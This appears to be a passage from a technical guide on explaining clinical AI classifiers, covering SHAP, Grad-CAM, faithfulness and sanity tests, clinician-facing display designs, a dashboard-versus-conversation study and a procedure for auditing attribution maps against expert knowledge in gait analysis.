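SHAP computes attributions from a model's predictions for altered versions of a case. It takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team fairly among its players. Here the players are the features of the patient's data, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and an average prediction. With n features, the score of feature i is

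φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model is given only those features. The formula gives the average change in the prediction when feature i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

Suppose an invented model uses only the ankle and knee curves. It gives true equinus a probability of 0.25 with neither curve, 0.45 with the ankle alone, 0.35 with the knee alone and 0.85 with both. The ankle adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.35. The knee adds 0.10 or 0.40, so its score is 0.25. The two scores add up to the whole rise of 0.60, but they do not show that much of it depended on having both curves at once.

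The number of sets doubles with each added feature. Treating each of gaitXplorer's 14 signals as one feature gives 16,384 sets, which is manageable. Treating each of the 1,414 points as a feature makes the exact calculation impossible, so software has to approximate the values. KernelSHAP approximates them by sampling sets and works with any model. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate the values efficiently. It would suit the random forest in Slijepčević's follow-up study, which has no convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use.

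A model usually cannot run with a curve missing, so SHAP software fills the gap with values from a background group of other people. The choice of group affects the result, because comparing a child with unimpaired children highlights different features from comparing the child with others who have cerebral palsy. Filling in values can also produce impossible combinations, such as one child's ankle movement and another's knee movement in the same leg, and the classifier's output for these may mean little. For this reason, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, warn that SHAP can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. SHAP is easiest to justify for tables with a moderate number of fairly independent features.

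### Tests to run before a clinician sees a map

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. A faithful map should change, because the network has lost what it learned. Grad-CAM's maps did change. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that produces sharp outlines, stayed almost the same and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. They also retrained networks on shuffled labels and found that maps could look reasonable even when the network had learned nothing useful.

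However, the results depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so failing the original test is weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing shows only that the map depends on the learned weights, not that it describes their effect correctly.

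To test an attribution map, a developer can remove the stretch of data with the highest attribution, record the class score, remove the next-highest stretch, and so on. If the map is faithful, the score should fall faster than when stretches are removed at random. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cautions that the result depends on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the developer tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true class.

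The choice of replacement matters for gait data. If 0 stands for the lowest ankle angle, "deleting" the ankle curve by setting it to 0 would give the child extreme equinus. The average curve of all the children in the dataset would be a better substitute. In gaitXplorer, this substitution could test whether the classifier uses the ankle curve to identify true equinus. If the score for true equinus drops sharply, the classifier was using the curve and Grad-CAM missed this. If the score barely moves, the result is less clear, because the other curves may carry the same information.

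A related test covers one small patch of an image at a time and compares the resulting changes in the score with the map. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) divided medical images into 256 patches and combined this test with two measures of overlap with radiologists' markings. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, but every vision-language model tested (one that handles both images and text) failed at least one. Even sound maps may agree only loosely with such tests. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) cites rank correlations of 0.209 and 0.170 for the Grad-CAM maps of two ordinary classifiers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of the mismatch may come from the patches, since X-rays with grey squares are also unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

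One test is to change the input slightly. If a tiny change moves the highlighted region without changing the prediction, a clinician should give the highlight little weight. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites work in which alterations too small to notice changed the attribution maps. A gait laboratory records several steps for each child, which provide more natural variations. Developers could compute a map for each step, or shift an angle by as much as a misplaced marker would.

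Horst and colleagues compared the stability of explanations from networks trained to recognise 57 healthy adults by their gait, using 20 walks per person. A simple linear network identified everyone correctly from lower-body joint angles, and a convolutional network reached 99.9% accuracy. The spread of the relevance scores relative to their size was 4.16 for the linear network and 0.49 for the convolutional one, so two almost equally accurate models can differ greatly in the stability of their explanations. Some of the spread comes from retraining, because the researchers tested different recordings on separately trained copies of each network. Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness, since a map that always highlighted the ankle would be perfectly stable whatever the network relied on.

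### Why agreement with radiologists is a different test

The best-known medical benchmark, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists did the same task to provide a human score. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its brightest point fell inside the outlined area 29.4% less often, in relative terms, than the point the second group chose. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. It was 65.9% for lung lesions.

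Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match may be caused by either the model or the attribution method. In their study, the classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have recognised the devices from something nearby, or it may have used the devices themselves and the map was wrong. The benchmark measures plausibility, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

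A method can become more plausible while becoming less faithful. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* tested a new mapping method called PACE on three types of network. PACE's maps overlapped better with radiologists' markings than ordinary class activation maps did, at least by a lenient standard, but on all three networks they matched the effect of covering patches of the image less well. The study concludes that PACE is useful for finding the disease but not for explaining the model. A developer who asked radiologists which map looked better might well choose the less faithful method.

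Chapagai and colleagues updated the benchmark in November 2026. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, on X-rays from one American hospital, and reused the markings from Saporta and colleagues. Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Both networks' maps had passed the weight-randomisation test.

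They then tested whether predictions with plausible maps were more likely to be correct, judging plausibility by how strongly a map's relevance was concentrated on the chest. Among the findings that the convolutional network reported at the original hospital, this measure separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.484, which is no better than guessing. The network's own confidence had an AUC of 0.646. At two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6% of the reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced the error rate to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50.3%. Adding the map measure to a confidence-based warning system never raised its AUC by more than about 0.01.

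The measure is crude, because a map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the tumour. A radiologist would notice the difference, but none took part in the error-detection test. Still, the test shows that software cannot spot a wrong prediction just by checking whether the highlights fall on the relevant part of the body.

### When methods disagree about the same model

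Developers can also run several attribution methods and compare the results. Brankovic and colleagues did this with records from Australian hospitals. To explain predictions of which adult inpatients would deteriorate within eight hours, they applied SHAP to a boosted-tree model, and both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, to a neural network. All the explanations ranked the same feature first for 84% of patients, but they shared the same top two for 20% and the same top three for less than 3%. For models that predicted children's readmission to hospital, agreement on the top feature was 55%. For almost every adult patient, a display of the three main reasons for a prediction could therefore have given a different list if the developers had chosen another model or method. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since breathing rate and oxygen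 level can indicate the same problem, and some reflects real differences between the tree model and the neural network.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues removed that last complication in *XALIGN* by applying every method to the same random forest. Their display shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side as heat maps, with one row per feature and one column per range of values. (LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions for them.) Squares on the heat maps show how many of the forest's decision rules involve each range. Neither of the two case studies is medical, but the comparison would work the same way for a table of patient data.

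In the first case study, a forest of 200 trees classified 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The three attribution methods agreed on the strongest patterns, such as a higher risk for long loans and for savings below 100 marks. All three also associated the youngest applicants with higher risk, but TreeSHAP and LIME linked several older groups to lower risk, while KernelSHAP gave those groups scores near zero. For applicants with other instalment plans, the attribution methods agreed, but the rules indicated the opposite effect on risk.

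In the second case study, a forest of 100 decision trees classified 2,148 weather events by whether ice in the clouds appeared in a weather model, in observations or in both. Here the attribution methods differed only in intensity. The minimum height of an event appeared in many rules but had little relevance in the attributions. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues explain that a rule counts fully even if very few cases reach it, whereas attributions reflect how much the prediction changes. Some apparent contradictions between rules and attributions therefore arise because they measure different things.

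Agreement between the attribution methods also needs careful interpretation. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so they are not independent checks on each other, and a difference between them is more likely to come from the estimation than from the forest. The heat maps also show averages over groups of cases, and methods that agree on average can still disagree about the individual case a clinician has to decide on.

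Three experts, two in visualisation and one in meteorological data, each tried the display in one session. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving a prediction and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction, and the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert, who knew less about explanation methods, had more difficulty relating the rules to the attributions. A gait specialist would probably have the same difficulty, so it makes sense for developers to use deletion tests to investigate disagreements before they show clinicians a map.

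## Displaying attributions so that a clinician can question them

Once attributions have passed such tests, a builder has to decide how to draw them. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 interfaces for health professionals and asked 12 professionals about the designs that recur in them. Their reasons for and against each design are useful, but like most work in this area, they are based on what people said about displays rather than on measurements of the decisions they made.

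### The clinic's own report or a new view

gaitXplorer kept the hospital's report and added shading to it. Clinicians could therefore read the patient's data as usual, without learning a new chart and without relying on the classifier.

Keeping familiar data in view matters even more when the classifier uses unfamiliar quantities. *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a display for models that predict complications after children's heart surgery. The models' features are summaries of the pulse record, such as its average, spread and slope, and few clinicians know what a high slope means. All six clinicians in a pilot study wanted to check the original records, and one estimated that finding them by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. VBridge therefore draws a line from each feature to the records behind it. This also helps expose bad data, such as an apparent cardiac arrest that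 the team traced to a faulty sensor.

VBridge can also highlight the minutes of a record that most influenced a feature. To find them, it replaces a short stretch of the record with a straight line and measures how much the feature changes. The highlights therefore explain the feature's value, not the prediction, and the model may hardly have used that feature. It is easy to mistake the highlights for the parts of the operation that most influenced the prediction, as one clinician did.

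Sometimes no familiar report exists. Huang, Lu and Ma (2026), in *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis*, estimate cancer patients' risk of death, week by week, from the pattern of which staff read or wrote which notes. Hospital software shows this activity only in dense lists and tables. They designed a circular chart with one bar per week to show the overall shape of a patient's course and leave room for other views, although they cite research in which people read many time-based charts better when the axis was straight. They did not test whether clinicians find a sudden rise in risk as quickly on the circle as on a straight axis.

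### Levels, colour and position

gaitXplorer's three levels of relevance are quick to read and avoid suggesting more precision than Grad-CAM provides. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *CheXplain*, took a similar approach to probabilities. Their system helps doctors who are not radiologists understand a network's findings on chest X-rays. According to *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021), it places each finding on a range from "unlikely" to "definitely".

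A continuous scale is better for ranking. VBridge shows each feature's SHAP value as a bar, red if it raises the predicted risk and blue if it lowers it. A clinician can then see which of two features contributed more, even when both would count as "high". With either kind of scale, the builder also has to decide what score the top of the scale represents. If the software rescales every patient's scores so that the largest is always 1, every patient gets a dark patch, including those for whom no single part of the data mattered much.

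The evidence on colour and position is mixed. In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) showed five critical-care clinicians three sketches of a patient's predicted risk over time. The first showed only the risk and its error, the second marked the more certain moments by shape, and the third marked the less certain moments by colour. All five mistrusted the coloured version because it reminded them of a faulty monitor. These sketches showed uncertainty rather than relevance, but the pale stretches of a gaitXplorer curve could give the same impression.

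Even so, the gaitXplorer clinicians preferred shading to overlapping filled areas, although shading also becomes unreadable where the two legs' curves cross. Separate plots for each leg would solve both problems but make the legs harder to compare.

When several features in VBridge depend on the same minutes of a pulse record, their highlights overlap, and the clinician should notice this. Cheng and colleagues considered outlined boxes, which were clean but did not make the overlap stand out, and translucent full-height boxes, which did but crowded the chart. With their clinicians' agreement, they chose a third design that combined the two.

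In the uncertainty study, all five clinicians initially preferred the plain version, but it mainly led them to discuss the risk score alone. The version that used shape led all five to discuss how the uncertainty related to the trend. A builder who had only asked which sketch they liked would have chosen one that prompted less questioning.

### One patient or the whole model

A clinician deciding whether to accept a label needs a local explanation, which concerns one patient's prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many patients, so it is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to use the classifier at all.

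One global display is the partial dependence plot, a curve that shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Sheng and colleagues recommend placing it above a bar chart of how many patients had each value, so that clinicians can see where the curve is based on few patients. All 12 professionals found this interesting, but two warned that it requires some knowledge of AI.

Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *RetainVis*, connected the two kinds of explanation. Their model uses up to six months of South Korean insurance records to predict whether a patient will later receive a diagnosis of heart failure. It gives every diagnosis, treatment and drug at every visit a contribution, adds the contributions up to a total s, and converts this into a risk:

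risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Contributions of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.7, for example, add up to 1.0, which corresponds to a risk of 0.73. A scatter plot places patients with similar contributions near each other. The user can draw a line around a group to see its most influential diagnoses and drugs, then open one patient to see the contributions visit by visit.

### How much to show at once

Two experts disagreed with Kwon and colleagues' belief that more information would lead to more precise diagnoses. One pointed out that a doctor has to check every contribution score, so the scores could slow a decision down. The other found parts of the display hard to interpret at first sight. Both wanted software that simplifies the record and picks out a few points worth discussing, with the full reasons available on request. The team concluded that the full version suits researchers and that clinicians need a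 simpler one.

VBridge groups features so that a clinician has less to look at. The clinician first sees the total contribution of everything measured during surgery, then can open that group to see oxygen saturation, and open that to see its average and slope. This works because SHAP values can be added together to give a group's total. However, a sum can hide strong evidence. If a high average pulse adds 0.3 to the score and a falling slope subtracts 0.3, the pulse group shows a contribution of zero, and a clinician who displays only the five largest groups will not see it. A builder could avoid this by marking groups whose features have contributions with opposite signs.

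Many interfaces hide explanations until the clinician asks for them, usually after disagreeing with the model. This matches a survey by Xie and colleagues, in which 39 referring physicians were more likely to need an explanation when they thought the AI was wrong or were unsure who was right. But a clinician who looks only after a disagreement will miss correct labels that the model reached through shortcuts, and might never have opened the four suspicious explanations of correct labels in the gaitXplorer study. A hospital could find such cases, and still save clinicians most of the time that hiding explanations saves, by opening the explanations for a random sample of the labels they accept.

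Some interfaces also withhold the prediction until the clinician has entered a judgement, to keep the model from influencing that judgement. Nine of the 12 professionals interviewed by Sheng and colleagues thought this might especially help novices, while three objected that a high risk of something urgent, such as sepsis, should appear immediately.

### Questions a clinician can put to the display

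The simplest interactions are sorting and filtering, which let a clinician find the largest contributions or the data from one period. To help a clinician see whether a value is unusual, VBridge compares the patient with a group the clinician selects, such as infants, and marks values outside a reference range with an arrow.

Cheng and colleagues define this range as the 95% confidence interval of the average among patients without complications. Taken literally, this definition makes the range much too narrow. One comparison group contained 550 such children, so the interval extends only about 0.08 standard deviations on each side of their average (1.96 ÷ √550). If the values follow a normal distribution, about 93% of the children without complications would fall outside it. Clinicians found many values inside the range, so the software may use a wider one than this definition implies. A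 range of two standard deviations on each side of the average would be safer, because it covers about 95% of such children.

A what-if tool changes the patient's data and recalculates the prediction. VBridge moves one abnormal value at a time to the edge of its reference range. A clinician used it on an infant whose surgery and time on the heart-lung machine had both been unusually long. Resetting either value did not noticeably change the prediction, and he concluded that other factors were still important. But the two durations usually rise together, and resetting one leaves the other abnormally high, so the tool could not show their combined effect. Sheng and colleagues warn about this problem with correlated features in general.

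RetainVis lets the user add or remove diagnoses, move visits to other dates, and retrain the model to give selected items more weight. In the paper's example, an analyst examines a patient who developed heart failure but whose predicted risk was only 0.076. She removes some injuries from the record, moves the visits closer together and increases the weight of hypertension and several other items. The risk rises to 0.600. Because she changed both the patient's record and the model, she cannot tell which change raised the risk. An interface should keep editing the record separate from retraining the model, particularly since the retraining was designed to raise the contributions of the items she selected.

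The care-team system has a more serious problem, because its what-if tool does not run the model that produced the risk. That model is a neural network whose predictions are hard to interpret, so Huang and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on simpler features and took the explanations from it. They trained this second model on the patients' outcomes, not to imitate the network, so its reasons may differ from the network's. When the user reduces a feature x by δ percent, the software adjusts the network's risk p with the second model's coefficient β:

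new log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)) − β × (δ / 100) × |x|

For surgery-related activity, β is negative. Reducing this activity by 20% raised the average risk from 86.5% to 96.9% for a patient who had died, and from 46.0% to 50.6% for one who had survived. Huang and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern across the two patients, but a negative β makes the formula raise the risk for every patient when this activity is reduced. They present the tool as a way to generate hypotheses, and it should not be used to check the network's reasons.

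A counterfactual reverses the what-if question by starting from a different label and finding a change to the input that would have produced it. A gait specialist could ask how much less the ankle would have to bend upwards for the label to change from crouch gait to apparent equinus. Under the rule behind gaitXplorer's labels, only the ankle separates these two patterns, so an answer that changed the hip instead would be suspicious. Software can keep each feature within the range seen in the training data, but no patient may be able to have that combination of values.

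CheXplain shows real images of other patients, some similar to the current one and some dissimilar. Xie and colleagues found that referring physicians often wanted justification more than an explanation of the network. Justification here means evidence from outside the image that supports the finding. They recommend more explanation for radiologists and more justification for referring physicians. A similar X-ray may help a physician judge whether the finding is right, but it cannot reveal whether the network relied on a chest drain.

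| System | What a clinician can ask | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| RetainVis, by Kwon and colleagues | Which visits and diagnoses raised the risk? What if the record were different? | A worked example with a fictitious analyst, and comments from two experts |
| CheXplain, by Xie and colleagues | What did the network find, and how likely is it? What do comparable X-rays look like? | Six medical professionals tried a prototype |
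| VBridge, by Cheng and colleagues | Which features raised the risk? Are they abnormal? Which records do they come from? | Two case studies and two further interviews, with four clinicians in total |
| Care-team system, by Huang and colleagues | When did the risk change? Who was involved that week? | Two demonstrations, with 13 and 11 attendees, some of whom came to both |

None of these evaluations shows that a display improves decisions. After trying CheXplain, the six participants described the AI more accurately and in more detail. The findings they saw came from the network, but the other explanatory material came from clinical reports or from a radiologist who wrote it by hand, and software might not produce anything as good. The care-team attendees watched demonstrations, and some belonged to the project. All four VBridge clinicians had taken part in its pilot study. One of them expected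 a child to recover without complications, saw that the model predicted lung problems, and accepted the prediction after studying the reasons for it. Cheng and colleagues do not report whether the child developed lung problems, so it is unclear whether she was right to change her mind.

Clinicians may also leave useful tools unopened, as the senior clinician using gaitXplorer did with the group comparison. The clinician using VBridge wondered aloud what would happen if the surgery time were normal, and the researchers had to remind him that the display had a tool to test this. Developers could record which views clinicians open when nobody prompts them.

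### Dashboard or conversation

A conversational interface might solve this problem, because the clinician can type the question instead of finding the right view. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared one with a dashboard. Both used the same heart-disease classifier, a small decision tree that classified 80% of 60 test patients correctly, and offered the same SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if tool. Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part online, but the researchers excluded five for signs of improper AI use or other dishonest participation. The remaining five, mostly students, used both interfaces and saw different patients in each.

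With both interfaces, all five participants correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one feature. The results differed most when participants were asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five correctly answered resting blood pressure with the conversational interface, but all five named the feature that was most important for the model overall when they used the dashboard. The dashboard showed local and global importance in adjacent panels, and two participants said they were unsure which one the question meant. Clearer labels might have removed much of the difference, so the result is stronger evidence against that layout than against dashboards in general.

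Participants had other problems with the dashboard. Two could not find a description of the dataset, and one gave up on the partial dependence plot. When asked to describe the model, one participant using the conversational interface named the language model that ran the conversation instead of the decision tree that made the predictions. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the decision tree by how fluently the language model writes.

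On five-point scales, the median participant rated the conversational interface two points higher than the other interface for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, and the same for trust and likely future use. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces equally on everything. Five participants are too few to establish a general preference, but their ratings can suggest what to test next.

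The language model never receives the results it helps to retrieve. When a clinician asks why patient 42 received a prediction, the language model returns only a list of functions to run and a sentence describing what it will do. The system's own server runs the functions and inserts the results into prewritten templates on the clinician's screen. Barbu and colleagues chose this design because an outside company may operate the language model, and both patient records and explanations can reveal private health information. The design also prevents the language model from misreporting SHAP values, since it never receives them. It does not protect anything clinicians type into their questions, which still goes to the company.

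The drawback is that the language model cannot summarise the results or detect that it has requested the wrong ones. In a separate test of 343 requests, the model used in the study chose the right functions and settings 86.9% of the time, but did so in only 2 of 15 cases where the request conflicted with the earlier conversation. When the user had not named a patient, some other models picked patient 0 or 1 without alerting the user. A clinician could then receive an accurate explanation of a prediction for the wrong patient. The interface lists the functions it has run, so an attentive user can catch this, but a large patient name above every answer would be easier to check.

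All three participants who gave interviews wanted the two interfaces combined. A clinician could then ask about a patient in words and see the answer beside the patient's data. Barbu and colleagues have not yet built this version. It would also need local adjustments that neither interface offers. One participant, who worked in Estonian primary care, had to convert the cholesterol values into the units used there, and noted that family doctors do not have one of the test results the classifier relies on.

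## Comparing the explanation with expert knowledge and reading the disagreements

Even with a good display, people who see a highlighted region before making their own judgement can often think of a reason why it should be important. The senior clinician in the gaitXplorer study avoided this because he habitually settled on a gait pattern before looking at the shading. A hospital can audit a classifier the same way, by having clinicians judge archived cases before they see the explanations.

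### A procedure for the session

1. The expert reads the case without the classifier's label and writes down a diagnosis.
2. She lists the features that should matter for that diagnosis, as precisely as she can. "The ankle angle from the side, between 20% and 45% of the gait cycle" is much easier to check than "the ankle".
3. She sees the classifier's label. If it differs from her diagnosis, she also lists the features that would support the label.
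4. She sees the relevance scores and records every match and mismatch. A mismatch can be low relevance where she expected it to be high, or high relevance where she expected none.

Writing the list first resembles preregistering a clinical trial, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses before they see the data. In *Grand Challenge*, von Wyl and Bernard (2025) contrast preregistration with visual analytics, where analysts refine their questions as they explore, and call for workflows that combine the two. An audit could keep the four steps fixed and let the expert explore the display freely afterwards. Any idea from that exploration would then need to be tested on other patients.

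Several experts should go through the steps independently and compare notes only at the end. Specialists disagree about gait patterns, so a single expert's list may reflect personal habits. A mismatch that every expert reports deserves investigation sooner than one that only a single expert reports. If the experts talk first, they may agree only because the others deferred to the most senior person.

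The cases should include some that the classifier got wrong, to test whether explanations of wrong labels look more suspicious than explanations of correct ones. For these cases, the software has to explain the label the classifier gave. In both gait studies described below, the software calculated relevance for the correct label instead. That is reasonable for studying what a network has learned about each class, but for a misclassified leg it shows the evidence for a label the network did not output.

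Some of the explanations should be deliberately false, such as a map from another patient or from a network with random weights. If the experts find 16 of 20 real maps plausible but also accept 15 of 20 false ones, their approval gives almost no information about the classifier. The organisers should tell the experts that some maps are false, but not which ones.

### Skipped and misused explanations

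Clinicians are unlikely to work this carefully unless someone asks them to. Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about five kinds of explanation for AI advice on cancer prescriptions. They found two kinds of misuse, which Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) summarise in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. Some prescribers made decisions without really engaging with the explanations, because they were not interested, did not want the delay, or found the explanations redundant, too complex or irrelevant to the case. Others misunderstood the explanations or looked at them only to confirm a first judgement.

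The audit procedure also carries a risk that an expert who has committed to a diagnosis will look only for confirmation of it. The written list makes this harder but does not prevent it, since she may still decide that a highlighted knee is close enough to the ankle she expected. Software can help by calculating how much of the total relevance falls inside the regions on her list. For example, the rule behind the gaitXplorer labels uses 26 points on each of two curves, which is 52 of the classifier's 1,414 input numbers. If relevance were spread evenly, these 52 numbers would receive 3.7% of it. A share of 30% would therefore clearly indicate agreement, even though most of the relevance would lie elsewhere.

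Naiseh and colleagues then worked out possible remedies with eight participants. A system could require clinicians to take an active part in the decision, show them alternatives that challenge their habits, make them confirm a decision before it takes effect, or train them to read explanations. Most of these remedies take time, and delay was already one of the reasons for skipping explanations. In the team's later study of 41 practitioners, participants also skipped explanations that were long and redundant. The full procedure is therefore better suited to an occasional audit than to every patient. The interviews do not show how common either misuse is. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies they reviewed.

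### Four possible causes of a mismatch

Suppose every expert expected high relevance at the ankle, but the map highlights the hip. This mismatch has at least four possible causes, and a developer can test each one.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution is unfaithful | Replace the ankle curve with an average one, without retraining | The class score drops sharply, although the map showed little relevance at the ankle |
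| The classifier uses a shortcut | Change only the suspected feature, or match the classes on it | The prediction follows the suspected feature, or performance falls after matching |
| The classifier needs only some of the valid features | Retrain it without the ankle curve | Accuracy stays the same, and the remaining features are clinically valid |
| The expert's expectation is incomplete | Check whether the hip distinguishes the classes in new patients, after matching for known confounders | It does, and other experts can explain why |

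Testing the attribution first makes sense because the other tests depend on the map describing the classifier correctly. Among those other tests, one finding does not rule out another, because a classifier can ignore a valid feature it does not need and also rely on a shortcut.

Replacing a curve in a finished classifier tests whether that classifier uses it, while retraining without the curve tests whether any classifier of this type needs it. A network may depend heavily on the ankle curve and yet, when retrained without it, reach the same accuracy by using the knee instead.

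An incomplete expectation among the experts is the hardest cause of disagreement to establish. The network may have found a real sign of disease that clinicians have overlooked, but a shortcut that works in every hospital would look much the same. Experts should be slow to conclude that the network has found a new sign, especially if nobody can suggest how the disease would produce it.

### When either of two features would do

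A small invented example shows why a good classifier may ignore a feature that every specialist considers essential. Take two legs with true equinus and two with crouch gait. As in the labelling rule, a negative ankle score means the foot points too far down, and a positive knee score means the knee is too bent. Three simple models each calculate a total, and a positive total means true equinus:

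- The ankle model calculates −ankle.
- The knee model calculates 1 − knee.
- The combined model takes the average of these two totals.

| Leg | Ankle score | Knee score | Ankle model | Knee model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equinus, leg 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| True equinus, leg 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crouch gait, leg 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Crouch gait, leg 4 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

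The two scores have a correlation of 0.87, and all three models classify every leg correctly, but their explanations differ. For models this simple, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. The averages are 0 for the ankle and 1 for the knee. For leg 1, the ankle model gives the ankle 3 and the knee 0, the knee model gives them 0 and 1, and the combined model gives them 1.5 and 0.5. All three explanations are faithful, but a specialist who expected the ankle to matter would reject the knee model's explanation.

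Relying more on the ankle does not improve the model's accuracy here. This reliance may result from how the developers scaled the data or from the network's random starting weights.

The missing feature can still cause problems with new patients. A new leg might have an ankle score of 2 and a knee score of 0, meaning that the ankle bends too far upwards but the knee straightens normally. The ankle model gives −2 and the combined model gives −0.5, so both classify the leg as crouch gait. The knee model gives 1 and classifies it as true equinus. The models agreed on the original legs only because the ankle and knee scores rose and fell together, so their accuracy on those legs does not show which model to use for patients whose scores do not follow that pattern.

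### Why true equinus may not need the ankle

The same argument may explain the most consistent complaint about gaitXplorer, that relevance for true equinus was low at the ankle and high at the knee and hip. The classifier learned only to tell four abnormal patterns apart, and Slijepčević points out that the ankle looks similar in two of them, true equinus and jump gait, while the hip and knee differ. Clinicians, however, are used to comparing patients with healthy people, and the ankle is the most striking difference between a child with true equinus and a healthy child.

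The labelling rule strengthens the argument. True equinus is the only one of the four patterns with a knee score below 1, so the knee alone is enough to identify it. Similarly, crouch gait is the only pattern with an ankle score above 1, so a classifier can identify it without the knee. This could be why the clinicians found only moderate relevance in the knee curve of one child with crouch gait. Jump gait is the only pattern for which the rule needs both joints and the only one for which the clinicians accepted every explanation, though with three legs that may be a coincidence.

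Running the classifier on the legs of healthy children would be a simple way to test whether it relies on the knee or the ankle. These children have normal knees and ankles, so their legs belong to none of the four classes, but the classifier must still choose one. If it relies on the knee, it should choose true equinus. If it relies on the ankle, it should choose apparent equinus, in which the ankle is in its normal range. The result would need some caution because healthy legs are unlike anything in the training data. The test would also show how the classifier might label a child whose gait had become normal after treatment.

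None of this proves that the map was right, because a network that could manage without the ankle curve may still have used it.

### From one leg to the whole model

A mismatch in one leg may be an accident, so it helps to know whether it recurs. In the 2023 follow-up to gaitXplorer, which used 375 legs from 302 patients, Slijepčević and co-workers combined the Grad-CAM scores at three levels:

- **Decision:** the relevance scores for one leg.
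- **Class:** the median score at each point of the curves, over all the legs with one gait pattern.
- **Model:** the sum of the scores at each point, over all the legs in all four classes.

At the class level, the hip and knee were again highly relevant for true equinus during stance, and the ankle had little relevance. The two gaitXplorer clinicians had therefore noticed a general property of such maps. For crouch gait and apparent equinus, the ankle was highly relevant during stance, as expected, since the rule identifies both from the ankle alone.

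The map for jump gait is harder to explain because it also showed little relevance at the ankle, which the rule needs to distinguish jump gait from crouch gait or apparent equinus. The network may have used the pelvis and hip instead, since the map showed moderate relevance there. Grad-CAM may also have hidden the ankle's relevance, because it discards evidence against a class, and a downward-pointing foot is evidence against crouch gait. A clinician might accept this map because jump gait involves the hip, so the map is a good candidate for a deletion test.

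A median can hide differences in what a network relies on for patients in the same class. For some legs with jump gait, the middle of the hip curve was relevant, and for others its beginning and end were. The researchers therefore drew the individual curves below each median.

They also tested whether the extra regions were useful. Training the networks on only the side-view ankle and knee curves improved their accuracy considerably. A random forest did about equally well with or without the other curves, and its relevance scores were much more concentrated on the ankle and knee. In this dataset, the more accurate model was also closer to what the clinicians expected, and the extra regions seem to have hurt the networks' accuracy rather than added useful information.

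The knee curve unexpectedly showed high relevance during the swing phase, when the foot is off the ground. Slijepčević suggests that this could be either a bias in the data or a useful feature that clinicians have not considered. However, the rule calculates the labels entirely from the stance phase, so the swing phase can only help the network through its correlation with stance. Its relevance may reflect something interesting about how these children walk, but it cannot reveal a better definition of the four patterns.

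The published maps probably give too favourable an impression of the networks, because the researchers concentrated on the one design whose explanations were the most satisfactory. For some of the other networks, Grad-CAM highlighted nothing for entire classes, which was a clear failure of the attribution method.

### Checking relevance against statistics

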